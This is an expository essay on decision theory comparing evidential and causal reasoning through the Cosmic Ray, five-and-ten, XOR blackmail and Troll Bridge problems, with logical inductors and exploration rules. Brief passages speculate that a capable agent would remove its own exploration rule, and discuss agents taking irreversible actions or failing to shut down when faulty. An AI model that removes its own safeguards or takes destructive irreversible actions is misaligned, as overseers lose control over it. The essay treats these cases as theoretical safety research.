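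Jeffrey's test doesn't rule out the $1 for Eve, because both choices are ratifiable. If she has decided on the $1, taking it is worth $1 and accidentally taking the $100 is worth −$900. If she has decided on the $100, taking it is worth $100 and accidentally taking the $1 is worth −$999. Under the combined causal-evidential rule that Demski tried on the smoking robots, only the $100 passes, because it is $99 better than the $1 whether or not a ray has struck.

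### What the ray reverses

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, the forum writer shminux argues that the difficulty comes from vague wording. The phrase "would have done otherwise" could mean several things, so shminux proposes a definite reading in which the agent decides on one amount, tries to take it, takes the other instead, and then notices the mistake. Assuming that a ray is equally likely whichever amount the agent tries to take, shminux finds that trying to take the $100 pays more whenever the probability of a ray is below 50%.

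In a later exchange, another forum writer asked why the calculation left out the $1,000 check-up. Shminux replied that the check-up is equally likely whichever amount the agent tries to take, so it doesn't affect her choice. The critic wanted a general rule for leaving it out, and asked what would happen if the hospital charged $999 after one choice and $1,000 after the other. The critic also thought that dropping the $1,000 removed the challenging part of the problem, so solving the rest achieved little.

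The general rule is to include every cost, multiplied by its probability given the decision. If the check-up costs $999 for someone who decided on the $1 and $1,000 for someone who decided on the $100, deciding on the $100 is better by 99 − 199p dollars, where p is the probability of a ray. It therefore remains the better decision until p reaches about 49.7%. If p is one in a million, the check-up would have to cost about $99 million more after deciding on the $100 than after deciding on the $1 to make the $1 the better decision.

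So shminux's answer is right, even if we account for the check-up. But it doesn't defend EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, because their formula conditions on the act, while shminux's calculation conditions on the attempt. Describing the ray more clearly doesn't settle whether Eve should evaluate the act or the attempt.

Shminux believes more broadly that nobody changes the world by deciding, and that making a decision is a way of finding out which possible world one lives in. Eve reasons similarly when she treats taking the $100 as discovering that she lives in a world where a ray has struck. Shminux avoids her conclusion by grouping the possible worlds according to what the agent attempts.

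It also matters whether the agent pays for the check-up only when a ray has struck. If she instead goes to hospital whenever she suspects a strike, and is sure that she never decides on the $100, she will book a check-up every time she takes it, even if she took it deliberately and is healthy. Taking the $100 then causes the $1,000 bill, so a CDT agent with the same suspicion would have a good reason to take the $1.

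A commenter on shminux's post notes a similar difficulty for agents that reason about their own source code. Such an agent might estimate what would follow if its program produced a given output by using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. When the agent almost never produces that output, the inductor's behaviour is undefined, so the agent can't rely on the estimate.

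### Bets on a slip

Carl escapes the trap by ignoring what his act reveals about its hidden causes, but this can cost him money in other situations. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues that a bookmaker can use a Dutch book to exploit agents whose causal expectations differ from their evidential ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

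A commenter tested this argument on a variant of the Cosmic Ray Problem. Going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a ray strike subtracts another 1,000. Because the agent goes right almost only when a ray has struck, going right has an evidential value of about −1,010 but a causal value of about −10. Left is better by either measure. The commenter thought the bookmaker couldn't exploit the gap between the two values, because it would have to pay the agent enough to go right. The agent would then go right on purpose, so going right would no longer be a sign of a ray.

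Demski answered with bets too small to affect the choice. He supposed that a ray strikes once in a million choices and that the agent deliberately tries going right only once in a billion. The bookmaker makes two offers:

- Before the agent decides, it can pay one millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if a ray strikes and the agent goes right. The ticket is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it.
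- While the agent is deciding, it can take on the opposite bet in return for a tenth of a millionth of a unit. A CDT agent calculates as if choosing left guarantees that it will go left, so it expects never to have to pay out, and accepts.

The two bets cancel, and the agent has lost nine tenths of a millionth of a unit whatever happens.

An EDT agent that evaluates acts would accept the same offers, though Demski's original post, since replaced with a revised argument, presented this as a weakness of CDT alone. Given that the EDT agent goes left, it doesn't go right, so it too expects never to pay out. An agent that evaluates decisions would refuse the second offer, because deciding to go left still leaves a one-in-a-million chance that a ray will send it right. The loss in this example comes from assuming that the agent will do what it decides, which both theories do when they evaluate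 acts.

### When odd behaviour is a sign of a fault

Demski has also raised a more practical worry about CDT. A cosmic ray can strike a computer and change the result of a decision calculation. A program might try to protect itself by reasoning that if its behaviour looks strange enough, its hardware has probably malfunctioned. CDT could block this reasoning because it does not treat an act as evidence about its hidden causes, such as a hardware fault.

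Suppose a ray damages a warehouse robot's controller once in a million tasks. A damaged controller chooses to drive through the packing area at full speed one time in ten, and a healthy controller does so once in 100 million tasks. If the robot chooses full speed, there is a 91% chance its controller is damaged. Suppose also that driving on earns $100 if the controller is healthy and costs $10,000 if it is damaged, while shutting down costs $50.

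An EDT agent that treats its choice as evidence of damage values full speed at about −$9,082, so it prefers to shut down. A CDT agent keeps the probability of damage at one in a million, so it values full speed at $99.99 and chooses it. Intervening on the decision instead of the act doesn't help, because the damage came before the decision and its probability stays the same.

The combined rule does better in theory. If a choice is strong enough evidence of a malfunction that the agent ought to shut down safely, that choice fails the rule's test, because an agent that expected to make it would rather shut down. Demski doubts that this would make a machine struck by a ray any less likely to carry out the choice. The ray may have damaged the part of the machine that applies the test. In the Cosmic Ray Problem itself, the ray reverses whatever the agent's reasoning concludes, so better reasoning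 can't prevent the reversal.

CDT ignores evidence about damage only when that evidence comes from the choice it is currently evaluating. A CDT agent can still learn from what it did yesterday, or from a plan it has already recorded. A designer could therefore have the robot choose a plan, treat that plan as an observation, and then choose between carrying it out and shutting down. At that second step, a CDT robot would also put the chance of damage at 91%, provided the damage had not affected this part of its reasoning.

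Eve could follow the same order of steps. If she is sure that she decided on the $1 and then finds $100 in her hand, she should conclude that a ray has struck and go to hospital. Her mistake is to use that inference as a reason not to decide on the $100.

Demski prefers to protect against actual cosmic rays with fault-tolerant machines that repeat their calculations and keep spare copies of their memory. Suppose three computers each make an error once in a million decisions, and the machine follows the majority. The machine can then go wrong only if at least two computers fail on the same decision. The chance of that is about three in a trillion if the faults are independent, but it could be much higher if the computers share a power supply.

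Redundancy would make Eve's slips rarer without changing how she reasons about them. With an error rate of three in a trillion, she would take the $1 only if she put her chance of deciding on the $100 below about 27 in a trillion. But if she were certain that she would never decide on the $100, taking it would still be a sure sign of a fault, so she would leave it.

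## The five-and-ten problem and deliberate random exploration

In the Cosmic Ray Problem, the chance of a ray lets Eve assign a value to taking the $100, though a misleading one. The five-and-ten problem is simpler and has no rays. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this problem in *Embedded Agency* to show why it is hard for an agent to reason about acts it knows it won't perform.

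Suppose an EDT agent is certain that it will take the $5. The expected payoff of taking the $10 is then 0/0, so the agent's program has to substitute some number. If that number is below 5, the agent takes the $5, as it expected. Because it never takes the $10, it never sees evidence against the number and can keep taking the $5 forever. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same problem in AI systems that learn to estimate conditional probabilities. When the condition has probability zero, every answer satisfies the training objective equally well, so hidden influences can affect the answer.

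An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong too. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what it would get from each bill. If it proves that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

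1. If P has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the $5 bill pays $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

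More time to think doesn't help this agent, since the proof only works if the search is long enough.

### Bets that are never settled

Most agents can't prove everything they need to know about themselves, so they have to rely on probabilities. They could get these probabilities from the logical inductor that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). Its beliefs behave like prices in a market. If 50 cents buys a note that pays $1 when someone proves a statement, the inductor gives that statement a probability of 50%. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. The market covers statements about what programs will output, so an agent can use it to predict its own choices.

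Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It takes the $5 if the market expects a higher payoff from that than from the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant showed that such an agent may take the $5 every time. His construction gives most of the market's money to one trader, who deals in conditional contracts. A contract on the $10 pays whatever the agent receives if it takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the buyer gets a refund.

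The trader sells enough contracts on the $10 to hold their price near zero, and keeps the price of contracts on the $5 at $5. The agent sees these prices and takes the $5. The contracts on the $5 then pay what they cost, and the contracts on the $10 are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

Other traders may correctly value the $10 bill at $10, but they don't have enough money to push the price above $5. They can't earn more by being right, because their bets are only refunded. The market still meets the inductor's standard, since nobody can profit from a bet that is never settled. Garrabrant (2020) adds in *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms* that the outcome depends on the particular inductor. Some inductors would lead the agent to the better option, but there is no proof that all of them would.

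### Taking every action with probability epsilon

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, so that bets about that action are sometimes settled. Garrabrant's version explores without randomizing. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks the market's probability that it will take each bill. If the probability for either bill is below ε, it takes that bill.

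This makes the agent's behaviour random as far as the market can tell. Suppose the agent still prefers the $5. If the market's probability that it will take the $10 stayed below ε, the agent would take the $10 every day, and traders who bet on that would profit. If the probability stayed above ε, the agent would never take the $10, and traders who bet against it would profit. The probability therefore settles at ε, and the agent takes the $10 on about a fraction ε of days.

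Suppose ε is 1%, and the wealthy trader has $1 million and has to sell 1,000 contracts a day for almost nothing to hold down the price. Whenever the agent explores, each contract pays $10, so the trader loses about $10,000. After 100 such days, or roughly 10,000 days in all, the traders who bought the contracts have all the money. The price then rises towards $10, and the agent starts taking the $10 by choice. It still takes the $5 on about 1% of days, so it averages $9.95.

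For this to work, the agent has to actually take the $10, not just believe that it might, because the trader loses money only when a contract pays out. A listener at Garrabrant's talk found it awful that an agent would need such a rule to have accurate beliefs. Garrabrant agreed, but called it "the best thing we have right now".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Its agents give every possible history a positive probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. Every act then has a defined value, but without exploration that value can be badly wrong. An agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never try one and find out otherwise. The paper proves that, in general environments, suitable beliefs of this kind can make any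 set of deterministic policies an equilibrium, however poor the policies are.

Some learners may fail to learn what each action yields even after trying both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. The variant predicts its own actions as well as everything else. In one simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an adversary who picked the actions could stop the predictor from ever settling on this rule. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. They don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

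### What exploration costs

Exploring the $5 costs the agent five cents a day on average, but some other actions can't be undone. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a ruinous action at each decision, its chance of ruin is 63% within 1,000 decisions, 99.3% within 5,000, and 100% if it explores at this rate forever.

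*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration rule. It recommends that agents explore only when they expect the information to be worth the risk, as AIXI does, and ask a human early about actions that could be traps. AIXI's approach has the weakness already described, because an agent that starts out convinced an action is disastrous sees no value in trying it.

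One commenter replied that an agent might keep the rule if it understood what the rule was for. The commenter cited the "chicken rule", a version for agents that use proofs, in which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If the agent's logic is sound, it never finds such a proof, so the rule protects its reasoning and the agent never has to act on it.

Another commenter thought that an agent could learn mostly from the exploration of simpler agents. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same two bills. Few agents would then need to take the risk of exploring themselves. But, as the post's author replied, every agent in the standard design keeps exploring forever, whatever it has learned from others.

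### Acts tried at random and acts chosen for a reason

An agent that explores may take an act because it deliberately chose it or because a random rule selected it, and the results may differ. A $10 bill is worth $10 either way. But suppose a driver takes a mountain road only when a random rule tells her to, without checking the weather or fitting snow chains. Her records show how dangerous the road is for unprepared drivers. If she chose the road deliberately, she would prepare, so her records would be a poor guide to the danger she would face.

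An act chosen by random exploration is also harder to predict. *Predictable Exploration* points out that an agent learns from exploring only what happens when it does something unpredictably, which is the wrong information if a predictor rewards it for being predictable.

The Troll Bridge problem takes this to an extreme. Staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing it is worth 1, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent is crossing because of its exploration rule, which makes crossing worth 0. If the agent deliberately crosses a fraction c of the time and explores by crossing a fraction ε of the time, then:

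value of crossing = c / (c + ε)

An agent that crosses on purpose more often than it explores therefore finds crossing worthwhile and keeps doing it. An agent that never crosses on purpose crosses only when it explores, and it sees the bridge explode each time. It therefore keeps deciding not to cross, caught in the same kind of trap as Eve.

*Musings on Exploration* considers this an unfair test, because the troll attacks the method by which agents learn about causes. Someone could design a similar troll for almost any learning algorithm. The post also describes another problem with rare acts, which can occur without a troll. To estimate the chance of winning given an act, an agent divides the probability that it takes the act and wins by the probability that it takes the act. If the agent's estimate of the joint probability is off by 0.001, the result is off by 0.002 for an act it takes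 half the time, but by 0.1 for an act it takes 1% of the time.

### Exploring less and less

An agent can lose less to exploration by exploring less as it learns. In Garrabrant's proposal for this, set out in *Density-Zero Exploration*, the exploration rate must fall to zero so that the agent's behaviour approaches the best available. But the rates must add up to infinity, or a wealthy trader could survive all the losses that exploration causes.

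An exploration rate of 2⁻ⁿ on day n falls too quickly, because the agent would explore only once ever, on average. A rate of 1/n falls slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring altogether. On average, it explores about 14 times in the first million days and 21 times in the first billion.

Even an exploration rate of 1/n on day n can fail if some days matter more than others. Suppose the trader interferes only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rates on those days are 1, 1/2, 1/4, and so on, which add up to 2, so the trader can afford to mislead the agent on such days forever. The solution is to assign a positive weight p(X) to every set of days X that a fast program can pick out, with the weights adding up to one. The agent then explores on the kth day of each set X with a probability of at least p(X)/k. If the powers of two have a weight of 1%, the rates on those days are at least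 0.01, 0.005, 0.0033 and so on, which add up to infinity even though the overall rate still falls to zero.

Shrinking ε in the self-prediction rule doesn't achieve this alone. In a comment on the talk, Garrabrant described how a few traders could prevent exploration on a sparse set of days. In the example of the two bills, one trader makes the $10 look worthless. Another keeps the probability that the agent will take the $10 just above ε, so the exploration rule doesn't apply. This second trader keeps losing bets, but ε is so small by then that its losses never exceed a fixed total.

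The obvious way to prove that an agent keeps exploring is to show that, if it stopped, a trader could make unlimited money by betting against exploration. *A difficulty with density-zero exploration* raised the further doubt that, if results take too long to arrive, this trader's possible debts could grow without limit. Its author later withdrew the objection because the proof works as long as results arrive promptly on some suitable sequence of days.

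None of this helps with irreversible actions. If the exploration rates add up to infinity, the agent will sooner or later try everything, including an action that destroys all value for ever. *Density-Zero Exploration* accepts that trying every action conflicts directly with avoiding irreversible harm. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) nevertheless requires a rational agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often.

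### Exploring at an early stage

An agent can also confine exploration to an early stage of its reasoning. A logical inductor that has run for only a short time can't predict whether the agent will explore, so it can assign a value to every action. Others who have computed for longer can foresee the exploration, so the agent also learns what happens when it acts predictably.

Once the inductor has run for longer, however, it has determined that the agent won't explore, and the probability of taking the $10 returns to zero. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* turns this into a test for agents. The agent starts with accurate beliefs about its own behaviour, including how often it explores, then observes something that reveals whether it is about to explore. If it ignores the observation, it can still work out the value of each action, but it loses any other information in the observation,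 such as that the $10 bill is a forgery. If it uses the observation, some actions have probability zero again.

*Predictable Exploration* suggests that the early stage choose a policy for responding to beliefs that the later stage supplies. The agent then has to decide how early it can choose this policy without, in the post's words, "losing everything to the madness of the early stages," and nobody has a precise rule for that.

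A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration a hack and argued that good decisions shouldn't require sometimes acting at random. In the commenter's view, an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that uncertainty should be enough. Another commenter asked why, in that case, nearly every algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs explores. The reply was that someone who plays many rounds can apply what she learns to later ones, whereas an agent making a single choice would explore only to give its calculation an answer.

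### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) shows how an EDT agent can take the $10 without exploring. A CDT agent already does so, because intervening on an act gives it a value even if the act has zero probability. But Taylor points out that in a deterministic world, a CDT agent that always takes the $10 has to imagine a violation of physical law to work out what would happen if it took the $5.

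Taylor noticed that the equilibrium in which an EDT agent always takes the $5 is extremely unstable. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-trillion probability to taking the $10, its expected payoff given that act is exactly $10, so it switches. Eve's trap is more stable, since she could escape only if her chance of deciding on the $100 was several times the chance of a ray.

Taylor's solution defines the value of an untaken act as a limit of the values it has under beliefs that give it positive probability. An oracle here is a black box that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A conditional oracle takes four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, that each output 0 or 1, and outputs whether P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) is greater than P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1). In the five-and-ten problem, where winning means getting the $10, the agent asks whether it is more likely to win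 given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5, then acts on the answer.

The oracle's answers can be random, so Taylor works with a probability distribution Q over all possible oracles for a finite set of programs. The definitions build on one another:

- **Fully mixed:** Q gives every possible oracle a positive probability.
- **Weakly leads to:** Q weakly leads to Q′ if oracles drawn from Q′ correctly answer questions about programs that consult oracles drawn from Q. To avoid dividing by zero, the test compares P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) with P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1). If the two are equal, any answer counts as correct.
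- **Leads to:** Q leads to Q′ if there are fully mixed distributions approaching Q that weakly lead to distributions approaching Q′. Averages of such limits Q′ also count.
- **Reflective:** Q is reflective if it leads to itself.

Requiring only that an oracle weakly lead to itself would be too easy a test. If the agent always takes the $5, both products are zero, so an oracle that recommends taking the $5 passes the test.

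Taylor uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1 under every reflective distribution, so it never takes the $5, even to explore. A fully mixed distribution includes some oracles that recommend the $10 and some that recommend the $5, so both acts have positive probability. The chance of winning is 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5, so a correct oracle must recommend the $10. This is true of every fully mixed distribution in the sequence, however rarely the agent takes the $10, so it is also true in the limit.

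This works because the agent knows the payoff program. An agent can work out by reasoning that $10 is more than $5, but it needs evidence to learn whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also defines the value of an untaken act as a limit, but its agents don't know how their world works. The beliefs used in taking that limit can be as wrong as the agent's prior beliefs, which is why so many bad policies remain equilibria.

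Conditional oracles wouldn't help Eve either. As her chance of deciding on the $100 shrinks to zero, taking it still looks like a sign of a ray, so in the limit she would still choose the $1.

Taylor compares the method to Selten's trembling-hand perfection, which also takes a limit as the probability of error goes to zero. But Selten's players can work out the payoff of each move without considering how likely they are to make it. An EDT agent conditions on its own act, so it needs some chance of error in the choice it is making. Taylor's definition also allows errors to be correlated in any way, whereas Selten's errors are independent.

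### A threat with probability zero

Correlated errors cause trouble when there are more than two options. Taylor's agent handles these cases by splitting into parts. The first part either takes the first option or passes control to the second part, which chooses among the rest. Taylor gave a proof that this works for a choice between $5, $10 and $15, but later reported a counterexample in a comment on the post.

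The first part can take a payoff of 0 or pass. If it passes, the second part chooses between 1/2 and 1. The agent should obviously end up with 1, but it can get stuck on 1/2. Suppose the beliefs approaching the limit are as follows, with ε shrinking to zero:

| First part | Second part | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Chooses 1/2 | 1 − ε − ε² | 1/2 |
| Passes | Chooses 1 | 0.4ε | 1 |
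| Takes 0 | Chooses 1 | 0.6ε | 0 |
| Takes 0 | Chooses 1/2 | ε² | 0 |

The second part's program outputs a choice whether or not it gets control. Given that it chooses 1, there is a 60% chance that the first part takes 0, so choosing 1 is worth only 0.4. Choosing 1/2 is worth almost 1/2, so the oracle recommends it. The oracle also recommends that the first part pass, because passing is worth about 1/2 and taking 0 is worth nothing. In the limit, the first part always passes and the second part always chooses 1/2.

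The first part in effect threatens to ruin both of them if the second part chooses 1. In the limit, it carries out the threat with probability zero, and it would gain nothing by doing so, like the monopolist who plans a price war. If the slips were independent, the threat would disappear, because the first part would be no more likely to take 0 when the second part chose 1.

Taylor suggests letting the oracle compare all three options in a single question. That would remove the split in this example, but Taylor still considers such threats a serious problem for decisions made in sequence and for groups of agents with a common goal.

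### Several agents with one oracle

When several agents consult the same oracle, their choices can be correlated even if they never communicate. Suppose every combination of moves has a positive probability. The distribution over combinations can then come from a reflective oracle distribution exactly when each player i is indifferent between all her moves:

E[Uᵢ | player i chooses a] = E[Uᵢ | player i chooses b]

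In van Fraassen's example, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and four years if both confess. If only one confesses, he serves no time and the other serves ten years. Suppose both stay silent with probability 15/26, both confess with probability 5/26, and each prisoner is the only one to confess with probability 3/26. A prisoner then expects to serve 2.5 years whether he stays silent or confesses, so this is an equilibrium.

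When an outcome has probability zero, the test's result depends on which limit is taken. As under Jeffrey's test, the prisoners do better to stay silent if their rare slips nearly always coincide, and to confess if they slip independently. Conditional oracles allow both results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses slips that coincide to justify cooperation between identical agents. The paper distinguishes this from a correlated equilibrium, in which a player who considers disobeying her instruction doesn't expect the others to change their moves.

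Players who share an oracle may not get the best result they could reach by acting alike. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. Swerving is always worth 4, going straight is worth 5 if the other driver swerves, and a crash is worth 0. If each independently goes straight 10% of the time, each expects 4.05, which is the most they can get by using the same probability. But a driver who goes straight can then expect 4.5, so the oracle's answer would be for both to go straight every time. In every equilibrium where all four outcomes are possible, each driver gets 4.

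## Predictors that respond to an agent's random choices

An agent can learn what its acts cause through exploration only if the random draw is independent of everything else that affects the result. In 2017 Demski proved that evidential and causal decision theory allow the same choices under a condition of this kind.

In Demski's setting, the agent's decision D is a mixed strategy, and its act A is a draw from that strategy. The theorem has four assumptions:

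- The agent gives a probability above some small minimum, ε, only to acts with the highest expected value.
- It gives every act a probability of at least ε, so that every expected value is defined.
- It knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts, so its choice has to be ratifiable.
- The mixed strategy is the only direct cause of the act. The random draw is therefore independent of everything that the act doesn't cause.

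Let s stand for everything that affects the payoff and that the act doesn't cause. By the last assumption, D screens off A from s:

P(s | A = a, D = d) = P(s | D = d)

An evidential agent that knows its strategy therefore values act a at:

E[U | A = a, D = d] = Σₛ P(s | D = d) × U(a, s)

A causal agent that knows its strategy uses the same sum, because setting the act from outside doesn't change s. The two agents therefore agree on the value of each act, so they allow the same mixed strategies.

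In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor knows that the agent takes one box 99% of the time and fills the opaque box with 99% probability, but can't foresee the outcome of each random draw. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, as it was when the predictor couldn't foresee slips. Under both theories, the agent abandons this strategy and takes both boxes as often as exploration permits.

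An evidential agent that scored strategies rather than acts would instead prefer taking one box 99% of the time, which is worth $990,010, to taking two boxes 99% of the time, which is worth $10,990. Demski considered and rejected this approach because an agent that is certain of its strategy gives every other strategy probability zero and so can't condition on any of them.

The agent's self-knowledge can be approximate. If it is sure of each of its probabilities to within about 1%, its act can shift the odds between two candidate strategies by only about 2%, so the two theories' values stay close together. The assumption about the draw is more demanding, and Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls it the hardest to accept.

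### A reward for being predictable

Even when the draw is independent, exploration can teach an agent the wrong lesson. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, adds a predictor to the five-and-ten problem. The predictor is the market that supplies the agent's own beliefs, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent receives:

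payoff = A + 100 × P(A = 5)

It keeps the bill it takes, and gets up to $100 more for being expected to take the $5. With an exploration rate of 1%, the payoffs are:

| Agent's habit | Payoff from taking $5 | Payoff from taking $10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 on 99% of days | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| Takes the $10 on 99% of days | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it gets $5 more on days when it takes the $10. It therefore learns to take the $10, the market comes to predict this, and the agent ends up with about $93 a day less than if it had kept taking the $5. All the theorem's assumptions hold here, so evidential and causal agents make the same mistake.

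If the predictor foresees every draw, taking the $5 pays $105 and taking the $10 pays $10, so an evidential agent learns from exploring to take the $5. This habit averages $104.05, the same as with the first predictor. Foreseeing the draws changes what the agent learns from exploring without changing the average payoff of either habit.

*Predictable Exploration* points out that if an agent tried to get the same benefit by exploring on a schedule the first predictor could foresee, the agent could foresee its own exploration too, and the acts it wasn't about to take would again have probability zero.

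Garrabrant also describes a problem that foresight doesn't solve. The agent chooses between $5 and $10 after seeing the result of a coin toss, which the predictor doesn't see. After heads, the agent also gets up to $100, depending on how likely the predictor thinks it would have been to take the $5 after tails. Once the agent has seen heads, it can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, and after tails it gets no extra reward, so it learns to take the $10 either way. A policy of taking the $5 after tails and the $10 after heads would average $57.50. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player with nothing to hide may still accept a loss to act as if they had something to hide.

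### XOR blackmail

In the next problem, what an agent would do on receiving a letter helps to determine whether the letter comes. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from Soares and Fallenstein's work. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that asks for it. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

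- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical "exclusive or." In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the sender didn't put the termites there and paying doesn't remove them.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the homeowner pays with probability q if she gets a letter. If the predictor foresees her random draw, her policy has an expected cost of:

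expected cost = $10,000 + $990 × q

The best policy is never to pay. But an evidential agent who scores acts does so after the letter has arrived. The letter is always truthful because the predictor foresees the draw, so she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. She therefore pays, however well she knows her own policy.

Other predictors may know only the policy. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to learn the other's mixed strategy. Suppose the sender of the letter has this kind of knowledge and assumes that the homeowner will do whatever she does most often:

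| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresees the draw | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Predictor knows only that she usually pays | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Predictor knows only that she usually refuses | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |

When the predictor knows only the policy, an agent who knows her policy and has the letter also knows whether she has termites. Her act gives no further evidence about them, so refusing is $1,000 better whatever her policy. Conditioning therefore recommends paying if the predictor foresees the draw and refusing if it doesn't.

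This changes if the predictor has even a little foresight. Suppose it foresees a fraction f of the occasions when her draw goes against her habit. If she usually refuses, paying looks better once f is above about 1 in 99,000. If she usually pays, she will want to keep paying only if f is above about 9%. Neither habit is stable between these two values.

If the homeowner tossed a coin every morning to decide whether she would pay that day, the results would be unrelated to whether her house had termites. But the letter arrives only for certain combinations of coin result and termite status, so once she has received it, each is evidence about the other.

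Yudkowsky and Soares point out that neither the tickle defence nor ratifiability helps here. An evidential agent that knows it will pay still prefers to pay. It refuses reliably only if it is already certain that it will refuse, because then it can't calculate what paying would be worth.

Demski later described an evidential agent that does learn to refuse, but for a bad reason. Its exploration rule makes it take any act that it thinks is less than 1% likely. Suppose that termites strike one house in 10,000 and that the agent would pay at least 1% of the time. Nearly all letters would then come because it was about to pay, so on seeing one it would think refusing less than 1% likely, and the rule would make it refuse. This contradicts the assumption, so the agent must pay less than 1% of the time.

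Causal and functional agents refuse to pay no matter which predictor they face, but they disagree about what would happen if they paid. Yudkowsky and Soares's causal agent, Carl, thinks that if he had paid, the letter would still have come and he would still have termites, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. Their functional agent, Fiona, thinks that if she were someone who paid, the letter would not have come.

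### Demski's retreat

Before considering this problem, Demski had concluded from the theorem that if an agent knows its own strategy, evidential and causal theory can differ only where something prevents the agent from separating its acts from things they don't cause. Such an agent can't learn by experiment what its acts cause, and Demski thought it unfair to judge a decision theory by its performance there. In the remaining cases, both theories would arrive at the same account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

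Demski (2017) retreated from this view in *XOR Blackmail & Causality* because of the XOR blackmail problem. The predictor does prevent the separation there, but the problem doesn't seem unfair. In an obvious sense, paying has no effect on termites, and an evidential agent can't discover this by exploring.

Demski at first couldn't draw a causal diagram of the problem, because the letter seems to be both a cause and an effect of the payment. The solution was to use separate nodes for the payment and for what the homeowner's reasoning would output on seeing a letter. That output and the termites determine whether the letter comes, and if it does, the output also determines the payment. A causal agent intervenes on the payment, which has no arrow leading to the termites. An evidential agent conditions on the payment and reasons back through the output and the letter to the termites.

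### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem from the previous section, the random draw affects the payoff directly. *Troll Bridge*, a post based mostly on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a version in which the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for any bad reason, not just exploration. A safe crossing is worth 10, staying put 0 and an explosion −10.

As before, an evidential agent that crosses only when it explores learns never to cross on purpose. A causal agent in the same position that explores by crossing 1% of the time would put the chance of an explosion at 1%. Crossing is then worth 9.80, so it crosses.

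An agent that crosses on purpose from the start avoids this trap, so *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) treats punished exploration as bad luck for some learners and not as the real difficulty. The real difficulty arises for an agent that can prove things about its own program. Suppose the troll also destroys the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can then reason as follows:

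1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. I would then value crossing at −10 and staying put at 0. If I crossed anyway, it would have to be because I was exploring or because my logic was inconsistent.
3. In either case the troll would destroy the bridge. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one.
4. By Löb's theorem, I can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

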